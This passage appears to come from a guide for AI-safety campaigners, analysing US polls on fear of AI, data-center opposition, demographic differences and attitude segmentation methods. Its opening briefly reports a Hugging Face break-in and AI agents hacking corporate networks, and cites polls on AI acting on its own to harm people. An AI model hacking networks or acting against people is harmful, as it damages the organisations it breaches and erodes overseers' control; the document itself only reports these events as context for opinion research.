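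In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of respondents said AI could get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The Hugging Face break-in and other reports of AI agents hacking corporate networks came between the two polls. The similar results do not prove that the incidents made no difference.

A flat figure does not prove that the share stayed the same. The August 2025 poll covered 4,446 adults with a margin of error of about 2 points, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. If the October 2026 poll had a margin of 3 points, the margin on the change would be about 3.6 points, so the polls could easily have missed a real shift of three points in either direction. The share could also have fallen and recovered in the 14 months between the polls.

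The question is also poor at detecting stronger worry. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI could conceivably escape control, and now thinks it probably will, gives the same answer both times. Many people could still become more worried, since only 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from AI in an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

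The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is a question about AI's effect on society that Reuters and Ipsos have repeated since March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share calling the effect negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on September 20, the highest yet. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives that poll's margin of error as 3 points, so if August's was similar, the change is 3 ± 4 points and may be sampling error. The August poll also came after the Hugging Face break-in, so any rise since then could owe more to later news, such as AI companies' calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed.

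Comparing different pollsters' questions produces larger apparent changes, but they are mostly illusory. Between February 28 and March 2, 52% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Reuters' figure in October was 62%, but it had already been about 62% half a year before the Fox poll, so the frightening summer doesn't explain the 10-point difference. Reuters' wording, "could get out of control", is easier to agree with than Fox's "extremely or very concerned".

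The same caution applies to NBC's figures. In March, 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in November two-thirds of people who voted said it would do more harm than good. Some of that increase may be real, but the question's wording and the population surveyed both changed. Worry was already growing before the summer. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, so an increase in 2026 might only continue that trend.

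The format of a question can change poll results more than months of news do. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, which left almost nobody undecided. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said its impact was negative, 11% said it was positive, and half weren't sure or didn't answer. The negative responses differ by 18 points, although Ipsos ran both polls within about two months and asked about much the same subject.

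The incidents may have changed which danger people think of first. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of widespread job losses. More than half of every party and age group saw a high risk of hacking. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a mid-September CBS News/YouGov poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Without answers to the same questions from June, we can't tell how much of this concern developed over the summer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could test this better by asking the same panel its earlier questions again.

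The evidence rules out a large jump in general worry about losing control. It is too thin to say much about a small one.

### Data centers and electricity bills

Opinion about data centers, a subject with no connection to rogue agents, moved much more. Opposition stood at 49% in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 and reached 61% by the summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

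People could see the drawbacks of data centers. In a January Pew poll quoted by The Daily Signal, 38% said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% said mostly good, while 39% said they were mostly bad for the environment and 4% said mostly good. Fortune (2025) had already reported signs of a backlash in the off-year elections of November 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that by August 2026, candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centers. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates hurrying to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted.

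Electricity bills connect AI to the cost of living, which almost everybody already treats as a priority. This connection makes AI a more salient issue than fear of losing control has made it. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress.

However, a prominent complaint doesn't necessarily favor one candidate. In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, about 6 in 10 voters called electricity costs "a major problem" where they lived. Good Morning America (2025) reports that these voters split roughly evenly between the candidates, while CBS News (2025) reports that more of them backed Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican, who lost the election.

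It also doesn't follow that these voters want safety rules. Auditing OpenAI would not lower anyone's electric bill. A utility could settle a complaint about bills by charging data centers the full cost of the power lines they need, and a developer could settle a complaint about noise by building in the next county. Neither step would require anyone to test an AI model.

Some evidence suggests that the opposition is also about AI itself. In the exit poll, voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Some weren't persuaded when told that data centers help run GPS and Netflix, because those services already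 worked fine. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the same webinar that broader anxieties about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, but he also warned against dismissing the complaints about water and power as irrational.

The exit poll can't show which attitude came first. Someone may oppose a data center because they distrust AI, or may have begun to distrust AI when a company wanted to build a data center nearby. A pollster could distinguish these cases by telling a random half of opponents that the developer would cover all added power and water costs. Those who still object would be better prospects for a conversation about AI safety than those who drop their objection.

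The ballot results need similarly careful reading. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests in November, with voters approving 27 measures and rejecting 13 pro-construction proposals. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval requirements. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, but its count is a good reason not to read the results as a national vote. Ballot measures also don't make voters choose between issues, so people who came out to vote on the economy could reject a data center in the same election.

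### Worried, prioritizing or acting

An advocate can classify a group by the strongest evidence available about its members.

| Class | Evidence that a group belongs there | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | Most members say they are very concerned, with "not sure" available as an answer | Agreeing that something "could" happen |
| Prioritizing | Members name AI unprompted, or rank it above other issues, clearly more often than the public does | Calling it a "major factor", or having heard a lot about it |
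| Acting | Members have called an official, spoken at a hearing, given money or collected signatures in the past year | Saying they would, or voting on a measure that was already on the ballot |

The label should always specify the issue that a group is worried about or acting on. By these tests, American voters as a whole are worried about AI but don't prioritize it. The New Jersey residents whom PBS showed threatening legal action over a data center are acting on that project, and they may have no opinion about frontier models. In Michigan, younger union members told Mamo, a campaign adviser, that AI was making them stressed about their careers. They are worried about jobs, but these conversations don't show whether they would put that worry ahead of rent.

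Not everyone moves through the classes in order, either. A person may speak at a county hearing because a neighbor asked, then vote for Congress based entirely on prices.

People who prioritize AI are hard to find with an ordinary poll. If 1% of voters choose it as their top issue, a survey of 1,000 reaches about 10 of them, far too few to describe. Even the AP Voter Poll's 80,000 interviews would include only about 800. An advocate with a small budget would do better to start with people who have already signed a petition or testified at a hearing, and ask them what worried them.

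## Find which groups are worried and which want rules

Advocates can see from a petition who is already active. To find other people worth approaching, campaigns usually start with demographic groups, such as women or voters over 65, because pollsters report results for them and advertisers can reach them. But the groups most worried about AI aren't always the ones that most want regulation. For example, adults under 30 are now about as worried as people over 65, but young voters are less likely than older ones to think regulation is urgent.

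### Age

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks. The share who were more concerned rose with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those 65 and over. Each age group had roughly 200 to 400 people. Even if these two groups had only 200 each, the gap would be 32 ± 13 points after allowing for the design effect, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

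Later that month, the Pew Research Center found a much smaller gap. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. The gap had been 20 points in 2024, but concern then rose by 16 points in the youngest group and stayed the same in the oldest. Polls from 2024 therefore understate how concerned young adults are now.

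The two June polls differed in their wording and in which young people they reached. In the institute's poll, 26% of the youngest voters were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the youngest adults in Pew's. The institute polled online volunteers, who may be unusually fond of technology. It also surveyed only likely voters, and many young adults don't expect to vote. In a Marquette Law School poll before the midterms, 27% of adults under 30 said they were absolutely certain to vote, compared with 76% of those 60 and over. Pew's random sample is the better guide to young adults in general. Young people who vote may be less worried than those who don't, but responses from a few hundred volunteers aren't enough to show that.

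Older voters are more eager than younger ones for federal action. In a May poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026), 84% of those 65 and over said it was urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30. When voters had to choose the priority for regulation, 88% of the oldest group and 66% of the youngest chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. If the poll included about 150 people under 30 and 250 people 65 and over, the 15-point gap on urgency would have a margin of error of about ±9 points before weighting, so it is probably real. The AI Policy Institute also found that younger voters were less likely to prefer required government review of advanced models to voluntary review (50% of those aged 18 to 34, compared with 65% of all voters).

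Most young adults still think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 74% of adults under 30 said so, as did 70% of those 65 and over, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The gap is 4 ± 10 points, so the poll can't show which group is more dissatisfied. People can think the government has neglected a problem without thinking the problem is urgent.

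In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, and voters under 30 were more likely to choose it than those 65 and over. Some older voters may have been reacting to the mention of China. In the same poll, older voters preferred to have Congress oversee AI, while younger ones leaned toward letting the technology industry monitor itself. So a young voter who wants AI development to slow down may not want Congress to slow it.

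On whether AI is moving too fast, pollsters disagree about which age group is more worried:

- AP-NORC found in October 2026 that people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and over. The Los Angeles Times reported this right after the results on AI's speed but gave no percentages by age.
- Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report that between 61% and 65% of every age group told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly.
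- Fox News found voters 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say AI use was moving too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* dates that survey to January, only a month after the poll in which younger voters were more in favor of a careful approach.
- YouGov (2026) found in May that 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% of all adults.

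In both polls that give a figure for young people, a majority of them think AI is moving too fast. But a campaign should not rely on this question to choose between young and old audiences.

The table compares younger and older people's answers to six other questions and suggests a decision that each can help with.

| Question | Younger vs. older | What it measures | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
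| More concerned or more excited? (McClain and Park) | 55% vs. 59% concerned | General mood | Who is likely to listen to a warning about AI |
| Will AI be good or bad for society over 20 years? (Gottfried and colleagues) | 48% vs. 35% negative | Long-term pessimism | Whom to invite to a discussion of AI's future |
| Careful or rapid development? (Fox News, December) | Younger voters more in favor of careful | Willingness to give up speed in competition with China | Whom to approach about a slowdown |
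| How urgent is regulation? (Fox News, May) | 69% vs. 84% urgent | Demand for federal action soon | Whom to ask to contact Congress |
| Has the government done too little? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 74% vs. 70% yes | Dissatisfaction with current policy | Who might accept more regulation of some kind |
| Required or voluntary review? (AI Policy Institute) | 50% of the youngest vs. 65% of all voters for required | Support for one rule | Who still needs persuading about that rule |

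Which age group is most worried about jobs depends on whether the question is about the country or the respondent. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, compared with 63% of those 65 and over. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs, although CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee losses. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people early in 2026 whether they could lose their own job or some of their hours because of AI, those aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, at 44%, compared with 29% of adults under 30 and 8% of those 65 and over, most of whom don't work. A union looking for members who feel personally threatened would probably do best to start with people in mid-career.

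### Sex

Poll results are much more consistent on differences by sex than by age. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. With about 500 women and 500 men in the survey, the gap is 18 ± 8 points. Fox News found that women were more likely than men to favor a slower pace and, in its next survey on the subject, to say that AI use was moving too fast.

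Part of this gap comes from women expecting fewer benefits. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that 33% of women and 27% of men thought AI's effect on them personally would be negative over the next 20 years. The difference in optimism was twice as large, with 17% of women and 29% of men expecting a positive effect. Women were also more likely to be unsure.

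There is less evidence that women want stricter rules. In the December Fox News poll, men preferred that Congress oversee AI, while women, like younger voters, leaned toward letting the industry monitor itself. Respondents could name only one overseer, so some women who chose the industry may also want the government to set limits. Even so, advocates should test a bill with women before assuming that they support it more than men do.

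### Income, education, parenthood and religion

Demographic traits overlap. Women live longer than men, for instance, so a difference in worry between older and younger people may partly reflect the larger share of women among older people. Researchers can separate such traits with a regression, which estimates how strongly each trait is associated with worry among people whose other measured traits are the same.

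Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a study of this kind by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025 its researchers recruited 403 people online in the United States and showed them 16 possible concerns about AI, including job losses, scams, weaponized drones and superintelligence. Half read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. Participants rated each concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The researchers averaged each person's 16 ratings and tested whether 12 traits predicted the average.

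Of the 12 traits, only being a woman (coefficient 0.25) and being spiritual (0.12) noticeably predicted worry. If the coefficient for women is in points on the rating scale, women averaged a quarter of a point more than men with otherwise similar traits. The study detected no link between worry and age, income, education or religiosity. All 12 traits together explained 8% of the variation in worry, so two people of the same age, sex, income and politics could easily have very different levels of concern.

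This is good evidence that demographic traits are a crude way to find worried people, but it comes from one small group of online volunteers, and the study may have missed modest differences. The average also includes concerns that have little to do with AI safety policy. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others too (the average correlation was 0.48), but many people still worry about fake videos and not much about losing control of AI.

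Other evidence on income and education is thin. In its December poll, Fox News found that 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to increase income inequality over five years, compared with 37% of those earning less. That is an economic forecast, so the lower figure doesn't show that poorer voters are less interested in safety rules. In April, Fox News listed women without a college degree among the most negative groups, with 60% viewing AI unfavorably. We can't tell whether education made a difference without the figure for women with degrees.

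The same problem affects the evidence on parents. In the December Fox News poll, mothers were more likely than fathers to favor a slower pace. But women in general were more likely to favor it than men, so being a mother may make no difference. To find out whether parenthood matters, a pollster would have to compare mothers with women of similar age who have no children at home, and do the same for fathers and men.

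Another indirect clue gives little reason to think parents are unusually worried. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on children's safety online, 60% of people aged 30 to 49, many of whom are raising children, expected it to be negative, compared with 61% of all adults. An advocate with a proposal about chatbots and children should therefore not assume that only parents will care.

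Religion is even harder to assess. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who considered themselves spiritual were slightly more worried, but religious people were not. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, describes a poll in which 56% of Jewish respondents supported national AI regulation, the lowest share of any group. More than a quarter weren't sure, which accounts for most of the difference. Jewish Americans make up about 2% of adults, so an ordinary poll of 1,000 would include around 20, too few to guide outreach. Churches and synagogues may still matter because they can ask their members to act, whatever the average member thinks.

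### AI use

Rutgers found that people who use AI every day were about as worried about it as adults overall (48% compared with half). Among all adults, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

In a more detailed comparison, the Annenberg Public Policy Center counted people as heavy users if they had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

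| | Never used AI in the past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users, who are about a third of adults, were less gloomy about AI than non-users by 25 ± 10 points. On regulation the difference was only 8 ± 9 points, too small to be sure of. Many people evidently expect AI to turn out reasonably well and still want more rules for it. An advocate who looks only for pessimists would miss them.

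Heavy use of AI doesn't seem to make people much better informed about it. Rutgers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%, though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried.

Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, according to Gottfried and colleagues. But young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, when they should be the most optimistic if using AI were the main influence on opinion. A poll would need several hundred young heavy users to show whether their views are closer to those of other young people or other heavy users.

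### Choosing a target group

A campaign that wants to raise support for a rule should consider both the size of a group and how much its members are likely to change their minds:

gain in overall support = group's share of the population × change in support within the group

As a made-up example, suppose a campaign could raise support by 10 points in a group that makes up 10% of voters, or by 4 points in a group that makes up 30%. The first choice adds 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 point to overall support, and the second adds 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points. Targeting the larger group raises overall support slightly more, even though its members are less receptive.

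That comparison assumes that the campaign can reach everyone in both groups. In a state with 10 million voters, the small group has 1 million members and the large one has 3 million, so the campaign would win over 100,000 people in the small group and 120,000 in the large one. If it can afford to reach only 500,000 people, it would win over 50,000 in the small group but 20,000 in the large one. A campaign with little money should usually choose the group where it wins over the most people per dollar. The group's size matters once the campaign starts running out of new people to reach.

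A group's expected change is also much harder to estimate than its size. If a test measured the change in each group with a margin of ±3 points, the gain would be 1.0 ± 0.3 points from the small group and 1.2 ± 0.9 from the large one. The large group's margin is wider because the same error applies to more people. With figures like these, a cautious organization might reasonably prefer the small group.

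Polls on worry don't measure this change, since a very worried group may already support the rule. Past changes in opinion give a rough idea of how much a group might move. Between early 2026 and the summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 41% to 57% among people 65 and over, and from 58% to 70% among those under 30. So older people can change their minds within a few months. But data centers were in the news and affected people's electricity bills, and a campaign about model audits would have neither advantage. A split-sample experiment, in which only half of the group sees the argument, gives a better estimate of the change.

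If the aim is to influence an election, turnout matters too. Suppose a campaign wins over 50,000 people in their twenties and 50,000 people over 60. Based on the Marquette Law School figures, about 13,500 of the younger group and 38,000 of the older group would say they are certain to vote. Including those who say they are very likely to vote, another 25% of adults under 30 and 12% of the older group, raises the totals to 26,000 and 44,000. The older group would supply more voters by either count, though people often overstate their intention to vote. For a public hearing or a petition, people who never vote can be just as useful.

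### Persuasion and mobilization

Persuasion means changing what people think, and mobilization means getting people who already agree to act. The most worried group is often the wrong one to try to persuade because few of its members still need persuading.

Suppose 850 people in one group of 1,000 already support mandatory audits, and 600 do in another group of the same size. An argument that persuades one in ten of the rest gains 15 supporters in the first group and 40 in the second. If one in 50 supporters responds to a request to call a senator, the first group makes 17 calls and the second makes 12. An organization should therefore send its argument to the second group and its request to the first. In practice, the difference in persuasion would probably be larger, since people who still disagree when 85% of their group is in favor may have firm reasons.

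The May Fox News results suggest a similar division by age. Regulation was called urgent by 84% of voters 65 and over and 69% of those under 30. Older voters look like the better audience for a request to contact Congress, especially since more of them vote. Younger voters leave more room for persuasion. Many are already worried, but they may need a reason to think that a federal rule would help.

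But some of the 31% may be unwilling to change their minds because they have decided that regulation would do harm. Others may never have thought about it, and they will usually be easier to persuade. A follow-up question can separate the two groups. Gottfried and colleagues report that 21% of people 65 and over weren't sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of adults under 30. Many older voters may want prompt regulation without a clear idea of which danger it should address, so a campaign might still have to persuade them that a particular bill is the right one.

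Mobilizing a whole demographic group also means contacting people who disagree. If a campaign asked every voter aged 18 to 34 to demand required review, about half the messages would go to people who wouldn't choose it, judging by the AI Policy Institute's poll, and some of them might call to oppose it. A short first message asking whether the person supports the rule costs little. The campaign can then limit its request for action to people who say yes, whatever their age.

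## Divide the public by attitude

Two 60-year-old Republicans can both worry about AI but want different policies. One may distrust technology companies enough to welcome federal inspections, while the other may oppose inspections because he distrusts the federal government even more. A campaign that knows only their age and party would send them the same message.

A May 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults suggests that the second type is common. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), older and more conservative respondents were less supportive than others of using AI, but also less supportive of having the government regulate it.

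Researchers separate such people by building attitude segments. They ask a large sample many questions, group people whose answers are similar, and only then look at who is in each group.

### How the Seismic Foundation built its segments

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains how the foundation used the answers to divide the public into segments.

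Respondents answered fifteen questions by placing themselves on a scale between two opposing statements, a format that avoids acquiescence bias. A made-up example is a scale from "AI will mostly help people like me" to "AI will mostly hurt people like me."

Seismic first put the questions on a common scale, so that a question with widely spread answers wouldn't count for more than the others:

z_ij = (x_ij − m_j) ÷ s_j

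Here x_ij is person i's answer to question j, m_j is the average answer and s_j is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Seismic then multiplied each person's row of answers, z_i, by the square root of that person's survey weight:

z̃_i = √w_i × z_i

The next step was principal component analysis, which combines correlated answers into a few scores. If people who distrust AI companies also tend to want slower progress, for instance, one score can cover both. The analysis starts from a 15-by-15 table, C, showing how strongly each pair of questions goes together, and finds the combinations of questions along which people differ most:

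C = Z̃ᵀZ̃ and C v_k = λ_k v_k

Z̃ is the table of everyone's weighted answers. Each v_k is a list of fifteen numbers that says how much each question contributes to component k, and λ_k measures how much of the variation in answers that component captures. The component's share of all the variation, and a person's score on it, are

share_k = λ_k ÷ (λ_1 + … + λ_15)

score_ik = z̃_i · v_k

The first three components captured 49% of the variation.

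The published formula calculates scores from the weighted answers, so a person with a weight of 2 gets scores 1.41 times as far from the average as someone with identical answers and a weight of 1. Researchers normally use the weights to find the components, then score people on their unweighted answers. The formula may only be a mistake in the write-up, but if Seismic's software followed it, some respondents looked more extreme than they were.

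Seismic then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the public as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each segment. The probability of finding a person with a set of scores x is the sum over all K segments:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, S_k)

Each segment has a share of the population (π_k), a center (μ_k) and a shape (S_k). The bell curve itself is

N(x | μ, S) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)) ÷ √((2π)^d |S|)

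where d is the number of components and the π in this formula is the usual 3.14. In words, people become rarer with distance from the segment's center, and they thin out more slowly in directions where the segment is spread out.

Nobody knows in advance who belongs where, so the software starts with a guess and repeats two steps. It first calculates the probability that each person belongs to each segment:

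γ_ik = π_k N(x_i | μ_k, S_k) ÷ Σ_j π_j N(x_i | μ_j, S_j)

It then uses those probabilities to recalculate each segment's share, center and shape:

π_k = Σ_i γ_ik ÷ n

μ_k = Σ_i γ_ik x_i ÷ Σ_i γ_ik

S_k = Σ_i γ_ik (x_i − μ_k)(x_i − μ_k)ᵀ ÷ Σ_i γ_ik

The steps repeat until the fit stops improving. The log-likelihood, log L = Σ_i log p(x_i), measures the fit and is higher when the model makes the actual answers more probable. Seismic then put each person in their most probable segment, so someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one segment and 35% to another counts fully as a member of the first.

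More segments always allow a better fit, so Seismic chose the number with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + q log n

Here q is the number of quantities the model estimates and n is the number of people. A lower BIC is better, and Seismic used BIC to choose twenty segments.

### The five groups

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) singles out five of the twenty groups because their members were more likely to take civic action and were also more concerned about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it. The five groups are Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians (later renamed World Guardians), Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

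Pascal's *One of the most comprehensive public opinion studies to date* includes a summary of the study, written by ChatGPT-4o, with a line on each group. Anxious Alarmists see AI as another symptom of a system in decline. Diverse Dreamers are hopeful but cautious, and care about children's safety and inclusion. Stressed Strivers feel overwhelmed by daily life and could lose their jobs. The summary describes Anxious Alarmists as "disengaged" but also describes every group as more politically active than average, so a campaign should check these descriptions before using them.

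Trippenbach and colleagues recommend the other two groups as the easiest to mobilize. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated, often do mid-level technical work, and protest much more than the average citizen. They use AI eagerly and are more willing than most people to let it manage their money. But they were twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, some connected this to a wider loss of control, and a participant from Illinois complained that rich people in technology see only dollar signs.

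The 31.2 million World Guardians are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They watch national and local television news, vote at high rates and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but were almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. In this group, 57% worried about AI making decisions in warfare, 54% about AI in politics and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. Sixty percent said there is too little AI regulation, the highest share of any segment.

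This is reasonable evidence that both groups are worried and politically active. It doesn't show that they would act on AI, because people who march or sign petitions may do so only for other causes. A direct test would be to ask members of each segment and a comparison group to contact a legislator about an AI bill, then count how many do. Seismic's later message test reported results by demographic group instead of by segment, so it can't show whether either group would act on AI.

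### Problems with twenty segments

Dividing about 10,000 people among five countries and twenty segments leaves an average of about 100 Americans in each segment. For 100 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points before weighting. The 60% figure for World Guardians covers all five countries, so the American share could be quite different.

Picking the most active groups out of twenty also exaggerates how active they are. Suppose 20% of the people in every segment had signed a petition. With samples of 100 people per segment, chance alone would typically put the highest segment at 27% or 28%. With all five countries included, and so 500 people per segment, it would be about 23%. This effect is too small to explain Seismic's strongest contrasts, such as "twice as likely", but it may explain the smaller ones.

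The model may also be too complicated for the data. If Seismic kept all fifteen components, each segment has 15 free parameters for its center and 120 for its shape. With 19 more for the segments' relative sizes, a model with twenty segments has 2,719. The 150,000 answers are enough to estimate that many on average, but a segment with only 200 members would give weak estimates of its 135 parameters.

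Keeping all fifteen would also make the principal component analysis pointless, because it would only rotate the data, and a Gaussian mixture with unrestricted shapes finds the same groups however the data are rotated. If Seismic kept only three components, the model would have only 199 parameters, but it would ignore 51% of the variation in people's answers. Anyone who wants to use the segments should ask Seismic how many components it kept.

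With fifteen components, each new segment adds 136 parameters, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 626 to lower the BIC. That is a substantial requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove that the new segment is a distinct kind of person. Answers to polarizing questions probably form peaks at the ends and in the middle of the scale, and it can take several bell curves to reproduce one peak, so some of the twenty segments may be parts of a single group.

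Pooling countries is a bigger problem for an American campaign. A German and an American who both say there is too little AI regulation are judging different laws. Seismic also weighted each country equally, so Americans had only a fifth of the influence on where the boundaries between groups fell. Trippenbach and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

The segments are probably least useful for reaching Republicans. World Guardians lean socially progressive and worry more than average about climate change. If a quarter of the roughly 100 American respondents in that segment were Republicans, a campaign would be relying on answers from 25 people, with a margin of error of about ±20 points.

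### Four classes of concern

Latent class analysis also groups people by their answers, but it is used when those answers come in categories, such as "very concerned", instead of on a sliding scale. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied it to responses from 5,255 US adults in an August 2024 Pew survey. The survey used a random-sample panel, so it is a better guide to the American public than the US fifth of a five-country study.

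The researchers used nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about particular risks, including biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information and job losses. The others asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. The probability of a particular set of nine answers, y_1 to y_9, is

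P(y) = Σ_k π_k × ρ_1k(y_1) × ρ_2k(y_2) × … × ρ_9k(y_9)

where π_k is the share of people in class k and ρ_jk(y_j) is the probability that a member of that class gives answer y_j to question j. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that answers are unrelated within a class. If 60% of a class is very concerned about jobs and 50% about privacy, then 30% should be very concerned about both.

| Class | Share of adults | Usual answer on the six risks | Distrust AI with important decisions | Say regulation hasn't gone far enough |
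|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29% | Extremely concerned | 79% | 67% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 43% | Very concerned | 68% | 65% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 18% | Somewhat concerned | 46% | 44% |
| AI Ambivalent | 11% | No usual answer | 38% trust it | Most evenly divided |

The two most worried classes were almost equally likely to want more regulation. Because Concerned Pragmatists are the larger class, they include more potential supporters, about 28% of all adults compared with 20% in Extreme Alarm. A campaign aimed only at the Extreme Alarm class would miss more than half of these potential supporters.

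Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in kind as well as in degree. Their table of answers only partly supports this. Three of the four classes are mostly people who gave the same answer throughout the list, "somewhat" in one class, "very" in another and "extremely" in the third, which is what a single scale of worry would produce. Some respondents may also have picked one column and stuck with it. The assumption that answers are unrelated failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, and many of those pairs were among the six questions that shared a response format.

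People in the Extreme Alarm group also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use behind the wheel as worse problems than other people did. The authors attribute this to a general outlook on risk, but the same pattern could appear if people in this group tend to choose the strongest answer.

Choosing the number of classes also took some judgment. The BIC was still improving at seven classes, the most the researchers tried. They stopped at four because the improvements had become smaller and because a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample. Rafe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Bao and colleagues found five segments among 2,700 adults in 2020, using questions about benefits as well as risks. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) reports two segments. The number depends heavily on the questions and the method,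 so a campaign shouldn't treat any one count as the true number of groups in the country.

The finding that Republicans and Democrats divide into similar classes is more useful. When Rafe and colleagues fitted the model to each party separately, the classes had a similarity score of 0.96 out of 1, though the lowest score was 0.79, below the 0.85 they had set as acceptable. Republicans had 1.2 times the odds of Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. If 40 of 100 Democrats in those two classes were in Extreme Alarm, about 44 of 100 otherwise similar Republicans would be. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio is 1.00 to 1.45, so the true difference could be close to zero.

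Party and the demographic traits together barely predicted a person's class (pseudo-R², a measure of predictive value, was 0.025). An advocate can therefore expect to find highly worried people in both parties but can't identify them from a voter file.

### Values behind the attitudes

Knowing how worried people are doesn't reveal whom they would trust to deal with the problem. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried to explain such preferences by measuring four broad values with four questions each:

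- Individualism is the belief that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism is a preference for more equality between groups defined by race, sex, wealth or power.
- General risk aversion is a tendency to avoid risks in everyday life.
- Techno-skepticism is discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

The researchers then built a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how traits, values and expected benefits relate to each other and to support for AI. The model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, but only 8% without the direct links from values to people's views on AI. Values evidently help predict support for regulation even after accounting for age, income and political orientation.

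Part of the improvement may be artificial. One of the techno-skepticism items states that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to an opinion about AI. Acquiescence bias would also make the answers look more connected than they are.

Expecting to benefit from AI strongly predicted support for using it but was much less related to support for regulating it. Older and more conservative people were less favorable toward AI in general but more supportive of using it in autonomous weapons and to predict where crime will occur, so someone might want strict limits on chatbots but few on police use of AI.

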